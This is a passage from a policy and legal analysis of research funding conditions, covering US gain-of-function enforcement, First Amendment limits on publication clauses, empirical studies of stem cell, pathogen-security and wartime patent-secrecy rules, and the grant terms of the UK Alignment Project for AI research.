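This standard gives some protection to a professor who honestly misreads a subcontract. Roth had much less excuse because a university officer had told him about the problem. The officer did not depend on the project and could consult the contract herself. Nobody in the NIH's chain of grantees was in a comparable position to check on the Wuhan laboratory.

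Roth's penalty was also harsher than any a funder could impose alone. He was in his seventies, and losing future grants might not have troubled him much. But he could be imprisoned only because Congress had made unlicensed exports a crime. No similar statute would have applied to a scientist who failed to report that a virus had grown too well.

### The enforcement terms of the 2026 biology policy

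The July 2026 policy, which bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, gives agencies several ways to catch and punish breaches. Every scientist who applies for federal life-science money must state in writing whether the proposal falls or might fall into the banned category. An official at the institution must certify that the application is truthful. The independent review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year.

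These audits address a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which HHS saw only the projects NIAID referred. But 25% is a maximum, so the body could audit far fewer projects. An auditor who reads only the proposal would also miss an experiment that later gave a surprising result, as EcoHealth's may have.

If something unexpected happens during a project, the policy relies on scientists to stop work and report it themselves within 24 hours. This deadline is clearer than the "immediately" in EcoHealth's award, but the trigger is vaguer because scientists must judge whether the work could have serious consequences for society instead of comparing a measurement with a numerical threshold.

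A recipient that breaches the conditions can lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's, so a university could in principle lose funding for uninvolved laboratories. Recipients can also be penalised for failing to recognise dangerous research, which may include honest mistakes.

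The threat of penalties reaches further because a university must also report risky work that others pay for. A federal grant in one part of an institution may therefore bring a privately funded project elsewhere in it under these duties, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's guide (Baer, 2026). Nobody has yet explained how much detail the annual reports must contain.

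### The False Claims Act

The largest financial penalty threatened in the policy comes from the False Claims Act, an 1863 law passed to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private people who know of the fraud, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

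Universities have reason to take penalties for breach seriously. In 2019, Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case over falsified data in grant applications and reports, and the former employee who brought the case received more than $30 million.

A false statement breaks the law only if it is "material", meaning it could affect the government's decision to pay. The U.S. government therefore told agencies to make recipients confirm in each life-science award that compliance with the policy is material to payment. Agencies have until January 16, 2027, to add this language.

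The confirmation may not settle the matter in court. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. Judges also consider whether the agency withholds money when it learns of a breach. A university accused under the policy could look for cases in which the agency had kept paying. Behaviour like the NIH's award of two new grants to EcoHealth in 2020, during their dispute over an earlier one, would help its defence.

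The Act could still improve detection, because laboratory staff see results long before an outside auditor does and might report a breach that the head of the laboratory had concealed. The Act would help much less in a foreign laboratory, where staff may know nothing about American law or have good reason to fear their own government.

### Deterrence and excessive caution

Heavy penalties work best on people who know they are breaking a rule. When the rule is vague, the penalties also frighten people who are doing nothing wrong.

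Undark describes how this happened to influenza researchers after the 2014 pause. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, had a grant held up for months although he considered the strain low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory work on ordinary seasonal influenza. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. Biosafety officers, who thought the viruses needed special permission, brought police to confiscate them, and the FBI phoned her soon afterwards. Lakdawala says the university eventually agreed that the viruses were not dangerous. The university told Undark it had followed proper procedures.

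These accounts come from only a few scientists and cannot show how much useful research the rules prevented, but they show why a university might be overcautious. The university risks its federal funding if it approves a dangerous project, while the scientist bears most of the loss if it stops a harmless one. The 2026 policy worsens this imbalance by threatening the whole institution with penalties.

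Honest disclosure can also lead to long delays and extra work. An anonymous scientist told Undark that they applied to the NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened coronavirus. The NIH required a special review, which took hundreds of hours of work and ended in a rejection in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful. Such cases give scientists a reason to answer "no" on a form when their project is borderline. Random audits discourage this, but they don't stop scientists from dropping the subject altogether.

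A promise of leniency would encourage scientists to report honest mistakes. American aviation regulators waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional errors. The biology policy offers scientists no such protection, so a researcher who is unsure whether a result falls under the policy must weigh the risk of staying silent against the risk of reporting it.

### Self-reporting and inspection

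Most federal oversight of grants still depends on what recipients choose to report. The NIH's current rules on genetic engineering require institutions to report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, and certain exposures to pathogens immediately. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing these rules with a broader biosafety policy. Each institution would submit a written assurance of compliance, which would last four years and need the agency's approval (NIH, 2026).

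Extra paperwork will achieve little if officials don't read it. The Washington Times (2023) quotes a finding that the NIH had not received 81 of 109 required annual audit reports from foreign grantees. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Did Not Consistently Meet Federal Single Audit Requirements for Extramural Grants* reports that the agency had also missed a six-month deadline for following up audit findings. EcoHealth's late report fits this pattern, and a reminder in October 2019 would have taken the NIH almost no effort.

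Inspectors who don't rely on the recipient's word can do better at detecting some breaches, but not others. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, and its inspectors can check locks, training and inventories. To find out whether a virus grew tenfold, an inspector would need the laboratory's notebooks and enough expertise to interpret them.

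The NIH asked EcoHealth in July 2020, and again in October, to arrange an outside inspection of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH had already cut off the institute's funding, so the institute had little to gain by agreeing. A funder has the most influence while it is still paying, so it should collect records then. In 2023 the NIH adopted a rule along these lines, requiring foreign partners to give the main grantee access to their notebooks and data at least once a year.

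## Legal limits on conditions that restrict speech

A funder can ask to see laboratory notebooks with little legal risk, but in the United States a public funder takes a greater risk if it demands control over a grantee's papers. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts treat scientific publication as speech. The amendment restrains only the government, so a company or private foundation can set any publication terms a university will accept.

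The government doesn't have to pay for anyone's speech, and a researcher who dislikes a condition can normally turn down the money. But under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, officials can't always use a benefit to make people give up a right the government couldn't take away directly. In 1972, for example, the Supreme Court held that a state college may not refuse to renew a teacher's contract because the teacher criticised the college's governors, even if it has no duty to renew. Four later cases show how far this doctrine protects someone who has agreed to a publication clause.

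### A CIA officer's promise

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. He later published a book about the CIA in South Vietnam without submitting it for approval, after letting officials believe he would. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

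In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six U.S. Supreme Court justices enforced Snepp's agreement to submit his manuscripts to the CIA before publication. They made him hand over his profits from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000, and left in place an order to submit future manuscripts. In a footnote, they rejected his prior restraint argument because he had signed voluntarily and the agreement was a reasonable way to protect intelligence. Writing for the three dissenters, John Paul Stevens argued that the power to delay a manuscript was itself a prior restraint, and that the CIA would have had to clear this book unchanged.

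An agency could cite *Snepp* to enforce a promise of review even when the manuscript turns out to be harmless. But the majority relied on the "extremely high degree of trust" in Snepp's job and his frequent access to secrets, and a university chemist on an open grant has neither. The majority also said that if Snepp and the CIA had disagreed about a passage, the CIA would have had to ask a court to stop publication. *Prepublication review quicksand foundation of Snepp*, published in Just Security, calls the decision highly irregular, partly because the justices heard no oral argument.

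### Family planning clinics and a remark about universities

Congress funds family planning through a programme called Title X, and it prohibited the use of that money where abortion is a method of family planning. In 1988 HHS barred Title X projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one, and required clinics to keep these projects physically and financially separate from any abortion work. Clinics and doctors sued over these rules.

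In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from advocating abortion. The majority reasoned that the rules restricted only the project and left the organisation that ran it free to speak. A clinic could still advocate abortion through a separate programme with other money, and a doctor could do so off duty. The majority contrasted the rules with a law the Court had struck down in 1984, which barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from editorialising. Under that law, a station that got 1% of its income from the government could not editorialise even with private money.

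The majority then warned that government funding does not always justify control over speech. It gave the university as an example, calling it "a traditional sphere of free expression" where conditions on public money must not be vague or overbroad. A vague rule leaves people guessing what it forbids, and an overbroad one also forbids a good deal of speech that the Constitution protects. The case was about clinics, so the remark about universities was not part of the decision.

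*Rust* protects funders most when they decline to fund a subject. The 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because scientists have no right to a subsidy for an experiment. *Rust* offers much less support for a grant condition that restricts what a university may publish afterwards.

### Stanford's artificial heart contract

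In August 1989 the NIH's heart institute invited universities to bid for two five-year contracts, worth about $1.5 million each, to study an artificial heart device. Researchers would have to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the officer then had another 60 days to decide. After that, they could only go to court.

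Philip Oyer, a heart surgeon at Stanford, submitted a proposal that objected to the clause. Stanford later signed the contract on condition that it and the institute settle the dispute. They did not, and the institute withdrew the contract at the end of August 1990. A week later it gave the work to St. Louis University, which apparently had no objection. Stanford sued. Its legal team included John J. Schwartz, presumably the lawyer who had advised Martin Hellman about publishing cryptography papers in 1977.

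In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene ruled for the university four months after *Rust*. The government conceded that it could not impose such a restraint on scientists it did not pay, so Greene had to decide whether paying them made a difference. He held that it did not, for two reasons.

His first reason was that the clause restricted the researchers themselves, not just the project. A Title X doctor could speak freely after work, but Oyer could not discuss the project's results at any time, whoever paid for the talk. Oyer had been developing artificial hearts for almost twenty years, so officials could not have separated what the project had taught him from what he already knew without prying into his thinking.

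Greene based his second reason on the Supreme Court's remark about universities. The contracting officer could block findings that might lead to "erroneous conclusions" and threaten public health, or that might have "adverse effects" on the agency. Greene asked who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, since the officer was apparently neither a doctor nor a scientist. He thought a careful researcher would publish nothing that the officer had not cleared. He ordered HHS to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

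This is the closest precedent for a publication clause in a university award, and it strongly favours universities. But it is one trial judge's decision, and other courts may decline to follow it. The first reason is open to argument because the government had paid for the results it wanted to review. The second reason doesn't depend on the first and would also apply to many clauses written for security purposes, although a court might give a security agency more latitude than Greene gave a health institute.

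### A pledge against prostitution

In 2003 Congress attached two conditions to its money for fighting AIDS abroad. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several groups that worked with prostitutes to prevent infection challenged the second condition. They feared that it would make this work harder and might force them to censor their privately funded publications and conferences.

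In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the US Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal HIV/AIDS funds pledge to oppose prostitution. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress may set conditions that define what its programme pays for, but may not use the money to regulate speech outside the programme. A group that had made the pledge could not then claim to be neutral "on its own time and dime". Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", because the government can always describe a programme so that it includes the disputed condition. Antonin Scalia, in dissent, saw the pledge as an ordinary way of choosing partners who share the government's aims.

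The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) interpreted *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* to mean that the government has wide latitude over speech within a federal programme but none over speech outside it. The case concerned a requirement to speak, but the same rule covers bans on speech, such as the ban on editorialising that the Supreme Court struck down in 1984. In 2020 the Court held that the groups' foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights, so a laboratory in Rotterdam probably could not use the amendment to challenge a publication clause in an American grant.

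### A sixty-day approval clause

If an agency made a university grant conditional on the term "submit all manuscripts for approval 60 days before publication", a court would probably strike the term down as written. It covers even papers that a private foundation paid for, and it does not state the grounds on which the agency may refuse approval.

The agency could limit the clause to papers that report the funded project's results. That would remove the problem Roberts identified but not the one Greene identified. The agency would cite *Rust* to argue that it may set the terms of work it buys. The university could answer that a clinic doctor may give the forbidden advice elsewhere, but a scientist has only one set of results and, if barred from reporting them, has nothing to say elsewhere. The Supreme Court has not decided which side is right.

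**The standard for refusal.** Greene rejected the kind of standard that lets an agency refuse publication of anything harmful to the public or the agency. A power to refuse only the publication of classified information is much safer legally, because the government may protect such information anyway. The clause in Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant, which covered "potentially classifiable" results, fell between the two. An agency could instead list the particular technical details to be withheld before the work starts. Researchers would then know what to leave out, but the agency would still have to justify suppressing unclassified facts.

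It matters whether the agency must sue to stop publication, as the CIA would have had to with Snepp, or the speaker must sue to publish, as Stanford would have had to. An agency could strengthen its position by treating its own silence as permission, or by asking to comment on a paper rather than approve it. Even then, the sixty-day wait might be open to challenge, since Greene also considered a temporary restraint inconsistent with the First Amendment.

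For an ordinary grantee, a clause that covers papers paid for by others is probably unlawful, whatever standard it sets for refusing permission to publish. People who have accepted access to secrets can be held to broader restrictions. Snepp's promise, for example, covered anything he wrote about the CIA for the rest of his life, whoever paid for it.

| Version of the clause | Closest case | Likely result |
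|---|---|---|
| All manuscripts, no stated grounds for refusal | *Alliance for Open Society*, *Stanford* | Unconstitutional |
| Project papers, refusal for "adverse effects" | *Stanford* | Probably unconstitutional at a university |
| Project papers, refusal only for listed details | *Rust*, *Stanford* | Uncertain |
| Project papers, comment without a veto | None directly | Probably valid |
| Papers by someone with access to secrets, refusal only for classified information | *Snepp* | Valid |

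Under Directive 189, agencies should not impose most of these clauses on unclassified fundamental research. If an agency does so anyway, the university must either negotiate or be willing to lose the award and sue the agency, as Stanford did.

### The grant terminations of 2025

Recent cases concern the termination of grants rather than the review of papers. In April 2025 the NSF, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Endowment for the Humanities sent form letters ending grants at the University of California, many on the ground, found in the Uniform Guidance, that the award no longer served agency priorities. Six researchers sued on behalf of their colleagues. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of terminations for researching "forbidden topics" and ordered the agencies to restore the money.

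The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and won in part. In the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), decided on May 26, three judges dealt separately with two kinds of claim:

- Some researchers argued that the letters were arbitrary because they gave no specific reasons. The judges held that this was probably a dispute about a contract, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, a court that mainly hears money claims against the government. They followed a Supreme Court decision of August 2025 about NIH grants.
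- Others had lost their grants because agencies thought their work expressed views in favour of diversity programmes or environmental justice. The judges held that these terminations probably violated the First Amendment, and kept the order restoring the grants.

In the second group, the agencies had picked out grants because of the views they seemed to express, regardless of which programme had funded them, so it was hard to argue that officials were only defining a programme's limits. According to Chambers' *UC researcher plaintiffs file for class certification and summary judgment*, the researchers asked the trial court in July for a final ruling and reached a settlement in principle with the Environmental Protection Agency.

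In a larger case, the Trump administration linked Harvard's funding in April 2025 to demands that included a rebalancing of viewpoints on campus. Harvard refused, and the government froze and then ended its research grants. In September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that this was illegal retaliation and ordered the government to restore more than $2.6 billion, according to *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026). The government had justified the cuts by citing Harvard's handling of antisemitism, but Burroughs found little connection between that and the research. ACE (2025), the university association that had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, reported that she also found the government had imposed "unconstitutional conditions".

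Burroughs's ruling helps individual scientists as well as universities. Harvard formally held the grants, but in the U.S. District Court's *Opinion and Order on Summary Judgment* (2025), she allowed an association of professors to sue because its members had applied for the grants, ran the research and had begun to avoid certain topics. If other courts agree, a scientist could challenge a publication clause that the university had signed without protest.

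On October 5, 2026, the government asked the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, to reverse her decision. Its lawyer argued that there is "no First Amendment right to money" and that Harvard's claim belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Harvard replied that it wanted protection from future retaliation, which only a district court could order. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) described the three judges as sceptical of the government. They had not ruled by early December.

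Courts have also disagreed about new grant terms. In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to make grant recipients certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. That April a federal judge in Chicago stopped the Labor Department from enforcing the term against a women's training group, partly because the term covered activities the government did not fund. In February 2026 the appeals court in Richmond lifted a broader injunction against the same term, reasoning that recipients only had to promise to obey existing law. The same reasoning could support a publication clause that only repeats the rules on classified information.

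These rulings would do little for a biologist whose grant ended because an experiment looked too dangerous, since ending a grant over danger does not penalize a viewpoint. Unless officials were using safety as a pretext to punish an opinion, the biologist would probably have only a contract claim, and might recover some money but could not easily get the project back.

### What lawyers still dispute

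Few lawyers would now deny that the government can decline to fund a subject, or that it can hold its own intelligence officers to a promise to submit their writing for review. They disagree about how far officials can favour one viewpoint when they hand out money. The law professor Eugene Volokh calls the law on this "complicated" in *First Amendment Likely Precludes Trump Administration's Canceling DEI-Promoting Contracts, Ninth Circuit Rules* (2026). The majority in *Rust* said that Congress could pay to promote democracy abroad without also paying to promote communism. The Ninth Circuit had to explain why cutting grants because of the views on diversity they promoted was different.

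Scholars also disagree about why a condition should ever be invalid when the recipient has consented to it. Harry Blackmun's dissent in *Rust* quotes Richard Epstein, who said the problem had "bedeviled" courts for over a century, and Kathleen Sullivan, who compared the Supreme Court's cases on it to a minefield. Epstein worried chiefly that the government can use monopoly power to extract terms that nobody would accept from a funder with competitors. Sullivan was more concerned that conditions shift power from citizens to the state and weigh most heavily on people who depend on public benefits.

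Epstein's theory would make a secrecy clause more suspect in 1940s nuclear physics, where researchers had no other source of uranium or plutonium, than in cryptography, where Adleman could refuse NSA funding and still get money from the NSF. The courts have not adopted his theory as a test. Roberts rejected Scalia's suggestion that a condition violates the First Amendment only if it is irrelevant to the programme or coercive.

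### Britain

The right to free expression is weaker in British courts. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires public bodies, including government research funders, to respect freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 allows restrictions that are clearly set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security and public safety. A judge would ask whether a publication clause was proportionate, without the heavy presumption against prior restraint that Greene applied. A narrow clause for pathogen research might well be upheld, but one as vague as Stanford's could be struck down because researchers could not foresee what it forbade.

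The best-known British cases involve former intelligence and security officers. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the highest court, let the government take the unpaid royalties of George Blake, an intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and published his memoirs without permission. The information was no longer secret, so the result closely resembled the one in Snepp. In 2002 the Lords also upheld the rule requiring David Shayler, a former security officer, to get official permission before disclosing information from his work. They considered the rule compatible with Article 10 because Shayler could have asked a court to review a refusal.

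Scientists have fought restrictive grant terms through politics. In February 2016 the UK Cabinet Office announced a clause forbidding recipients of government grants to spend the money on lobbying ministers or Parliament. Researchers protested that it could stop them from giving advice based on their own findings. In April the universities minister exempted grants from the research councils, and the government later replaced the clause.

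## Measured effects of funding and secrecy rules on research

A few researchers have tried to measure how funding and secrecy rules affect research. The most careful study of a funding condition concerns American limits on embryonic stem cell research, which the government imposed on moral grounds, not out of fear of the results. Two other studies show how researchers react when the government restricts a subject regardless of who funds the work. One covers the security laws for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and the other covers the secrecy orders that the Patent Office issued during the Second World War.

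### American stem cell research after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, and scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998 with money from Geron, a biotechnology company, while Congress barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal grants for work on existing cell lines, but not for making or studying new ones. States, companies and charities could still pay for all of this work. A scientist who took both federal and other money had to keep separate laboratories.

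*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how far American research then fell behind. It counted how many papers each year from 1996 to 2007 cited 16 important papers on these cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists had discovered the method in the same year, and the Bush policy did not affect research on it. Citations to those papers therefore showed how the American share of a popular new subject would normally change as other countries spent more on science.

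Their measure is roughly a ratio of two ratios:

(American ÷ foreign stem cell papers) ÷ (American ÷ foreign papers in the comparison field)

A value of 1 means that American stem cell research kept pace. The regression also adjusts for the year, the age of each cited paper and how often scientists cited it in general. For 2002–03 its coefficient is −0.88, and e^−0.88 is about 0.41, so American output was 59% lower than the comparison predicted. The researchers repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups:

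| Years | RNA interference | Neighbouring papers in the same journals | Other stem cell research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.72 (could be chance) |
| 2002–03 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 2004–07 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.05 (could be chance) |

The policy also affected research on adult and animal stem cells, because scientists who stopped working with human embryos could easily switch to it. The smaller gap in the last column therefore probably doesn't mean that the policy did less harm.

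American laboratories kept working on the subject, publishing 442 of the citing papers up to 2001 and 1,604 from 2002 to 2007, so the policy only slowed their growth relative to foreign competitors. In 2006, Owen-Smith and McCormick had found a similar relative decline by searching for keywords instead of tracing citations.

It is less clear that the funding condition itself caused the decline. American output was already about half the expected level in 2001, although Bush announced the policy in August and a paper usually appears six months to a year after a project starts. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the review of stem cell proposals. The policy was also the first to provide federal grants for this research, so scientists were reacting partly to the loss of money they had expected from the Clinton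 administration, and perhaps to uncertainty about the rules.

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, though the estimate was still about 20% below parity. The 25 top-ranked universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and raised about $50 million from donors within two years. State governments helped less at first, since the first state research grants, from New Jersey, came only in December 2005. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

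*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, goes further, arguing that the limits increased funding by bringing in states, industry and charities. Furman and colleagues agree that a lot of private money arrived, perhaps about as much as the government was spending. But American output in 2004–07 was 29% below the level predicted from RNA interference research, which suggests that this money did not fully replace what the field lost.

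### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress strengthened the rules that became the Federal Select Agent Program. Laboratories that held certain pathogens now had to register and submit their staff to security checks.

Dias and colleagues published a study of the effects in 2010. They compared research on two regulated pathogens with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules left alone. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the number of research papers per million dollars of funding:

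| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella*, unregulated | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reported the anthrax figure as a sign of the laws' damage. But research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. If the same general rise in costs affected all three subjects, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

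Even these smaller figures probably overstate how much the rules harmed research. The government applied the same controls to both pathogens, so the controls alone can't easily explain why anthrax research became so much less efficient than Ebola research. Funding also rose sharply after the attacks, and much of it may have paid for laboratories and expensive animal studies that produced few papers at first. Morse adds that universities were charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants, and that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money bought. Although Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps to run the programme, and co-chaired the committee that designed its first version, the objections are sound.

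Scientists published more papers a year on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, and more institutions took part in the research. New researchers joined the field, but many soon left. Morse suggests that some of those who left were students who changed subject after their degrees. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. A later survey found that 93.4% of investigators thought the government should regulate these pathogens. Scientists can apparently support a rule even when they find it expensive, which publication counts do not measure.

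### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

Between July 1940 and the summer of 1945, the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in every 25 patent applications. The inventors could not sell, publish or patent the invention abroad without permission. Officials lifted some orders early, but most lasted until a general order ended them on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800, mainly on nuclear energy, were still in force at the end of that year. An invention from 1940 could therefore have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for a few months, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of either invention.

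*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used these differences to study how secrecy affected later invention. It excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

Gross found that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all ordered secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than expected from its pre-war record and the experience of less affected firms. The effect was stronger for smaller firms and lasted until at least 1960. Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents.

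Firms with wartime government research contracts showed no clear change. They had a customer for their secret inventions, whereas other firms had often spent their own money on something they could not sell. This partly supports Leo Szilard's idea in 1940 that the government should compensate scientists for their silence. The contractors may also have coped better because they were larger, or because the government sometimes let them share secret inventions with military suppliers.

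Gross then counted how often later patents cited the secret ones. He compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year, because officials had tended to choose more important inventions for secrecy. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on invention by a few years before other inventors caught up.

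Unusually, Gross also tested whether secrecy worked. He found 1,143 new words, or stems of words, in the titles of wartime patents, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. He tracked their use in other patents and in the millions of books Google has scanned. Words from secret patents were no more common than the others until 1945, when their use jumped. Words from inventions that officials had considered keeping secret but left public showed no such jump.

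The test covers only what appeared in print, so it would miss espionage such as Klaus Fuchs's passing of atomic bomb information to the Soviet Union. Wartime classification covered many of the same subjects and may explain part of the result. The evidence is still better than anything available for the modern rules, and it suggests that a government can keep technical ideas out of public view for a few years during a war, when it can imprison inventors for disclosing them.

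### The gain-of-function pause and the newer rules

There seems to be no comparable study of the 2014 pause on funding some gain-of-function experiments, which was a true funding condition. At the time, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) called its impact "unclear". The pause affected 18 projects, few compared with the 1,008 grants awarded in fiscal year 2013 by the NIH institute that funded most of this work. CRS thought the pause might delay results, drive scientists out of the field or move the work to countries with looser rules.

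After the pause, an influenza researcher named Sutton told his wife that it might be time to give up academic research, according to the NZ Herald. He stayed, and Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes the new bird flu experiments he proposed in 2018.

Researchers studying the pause would have trouble identifying the right papers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that scientists often strengthen and weaken a pathogen's properties in the same project, using the same methods, so a keyword search would return a great deal of work that the pause did not cover. The NIH's grant applications would be a better source. According to its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the NIH continued to accept applications during the pause, so its files should show whether scientists stopped proposing these experiments.

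The effects of the NIH's 2025 suspensions are easier to study because officials selected about forty individual projects. Similar tuberculosis grants left off the list could serve as a comparison. But papers can appear long after the experiments, so early publication counts would include work done before the suspensions. The effects of research security rules are harder to isolate because agencies introduced the rules gradually from 2021, when the pandemic had already disrupted travel and foreign collaboration.

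### Why nobody can count the harm averted

Papers list dates, authors and addresses, so researchers can estimate a rule's effect on publication by comparing the number of papers in the restricted field with the number in a similar field. The harm a rule prevents is harder to measure, because an accident or attack that never happened leaves no record, and the worst ones are so rare that even a dangerous activity usually causes none.

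Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eleven projects still on hold after the exemptions had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of starting an outbreak. If all of them had continued for the three years of the pause, there would still have been about a 97% chance of no outbreak. The absence of an outbreak is therefore almost no evidence of whether the pause was necessary. Yet if such an outbreak killed a million people, the pause would have saved about 33,000 lives on average. Counting papers cannot settle whether the pause was worthwhile, because that depends on the assumed risk, which scientists disagree about.

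Laboratories sent the government 727 reports of lost or released pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Morse cites this but does not treat it as proof that the rules work. The security checks may have deterred thieves, or nobody may have tried to steal anything. Before the 2002 law, only laboratories that shipped or received these materials had to register, so there is no good earlier figure for comparison. Someone with some training might also be able to collect many of the pathogens from nature instead of stealing them.

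Harm from publication is even harder to trace because someone who misuses a paper is unlikely to cite it. Historians would not know that the open centrifuge report from Virginia reached Iraq if the head of the Iraqi programme had not later written about it.

The costs are also harder to interpret than they look. The missing stem cell papers were a loss to anyone who wanted treatments from the research. A successful ban on dangerous experiments should prevent some papers, and the same method would count those as a cost. Furman and colleagues could not have separated harmful papers from useful ones, and did not need to for their subject.

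### What a better study would need

A better study would begin with proposals, including those that officials rejected, instead of papers. It would follow the applicants for several years to see whether they dropped the subject, found other money or moved abroad. Reviewers who didn't know which projects had received funding could rate the danger and value of each one. Researchers could then tell whether a rule had stopped mainly risky or mainly harmless work.

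A study of these rules would also need a fair comparison, ideally one based on random selection. If the review body picked proposals for audit at random under the 2026 biology policy, it could check whether audited scientists later reported more problems, or avoided certain subjects more often, than unaudited ones. It could also compare projects just above and just below the threshold for stricter review. These comparisons could measure unreported experiments, laboratory accidents and abandoned projects, but not pandemics prevented.

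Funders would have to release much more information than they do now. Outsiders can't find out, for example, whether the applicant whose project HHS rejected in 2024 did the work elsewhere.

### Where the restricted work went

Only the stem cell study shows research moving to other funders on a large scale, mostly at universities that could attract donors or among scientists with foreign partners. The condition covered only federal money, so researchers could still turn to donors and foreign partners. The pathogen laws also apply to privately funded work. Dias and colleagues found that collaboration grew in some cases and shrank in others, which does not show how much work moved abroad. Inventors under patent secrecy orders could not file abroad without permission, and the affected firms shifted to other fields.

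The studies do not contradict each other, because each rule left researchers different ways to avoid it. A funding condition is easier to avoid than a law, but doing so takes money and connections that most universities lack.

Gain-of-function research can probably attract less private money than stem cell research did. Investors and patients' families hoped stem cells would lead to new treatments, but few donors would want to be associated with making influenza more contagious. Foreign governments are a more likely source of funding. CSET found American authors on only about half of the papers it identified from 2000 to mid-2022, so much of the field could continue without American researchers.

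## Publication terms in AI research funding

Nobody seems to have measured how funding terms affect academic AI research. Most schemes that pay outside researchers to study dangerous AI are only a few years old, and their terms differ widely. A British government grant leaves researchers free to publish unless the funder adds a restriction, while one American company gives researchers up to $50,000 of computing credits and can hold back their papers indefinitely.

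### The Alignment Project's standard agreement

In the summer of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, invited applications to the Alignment Project, which pays for research on how to stop AI systems from acting dangerously and how to design systems that don't try to. It began with £15 million, mostly for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI, published its standard terms as *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement*.

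Under these terms the researcher's institution owns the results. DSIT gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use them in support of other projects, and may publish them itself. Like the American government's unlimited licence to data from research contracts, this helps the funder spread a result but not suppress one.

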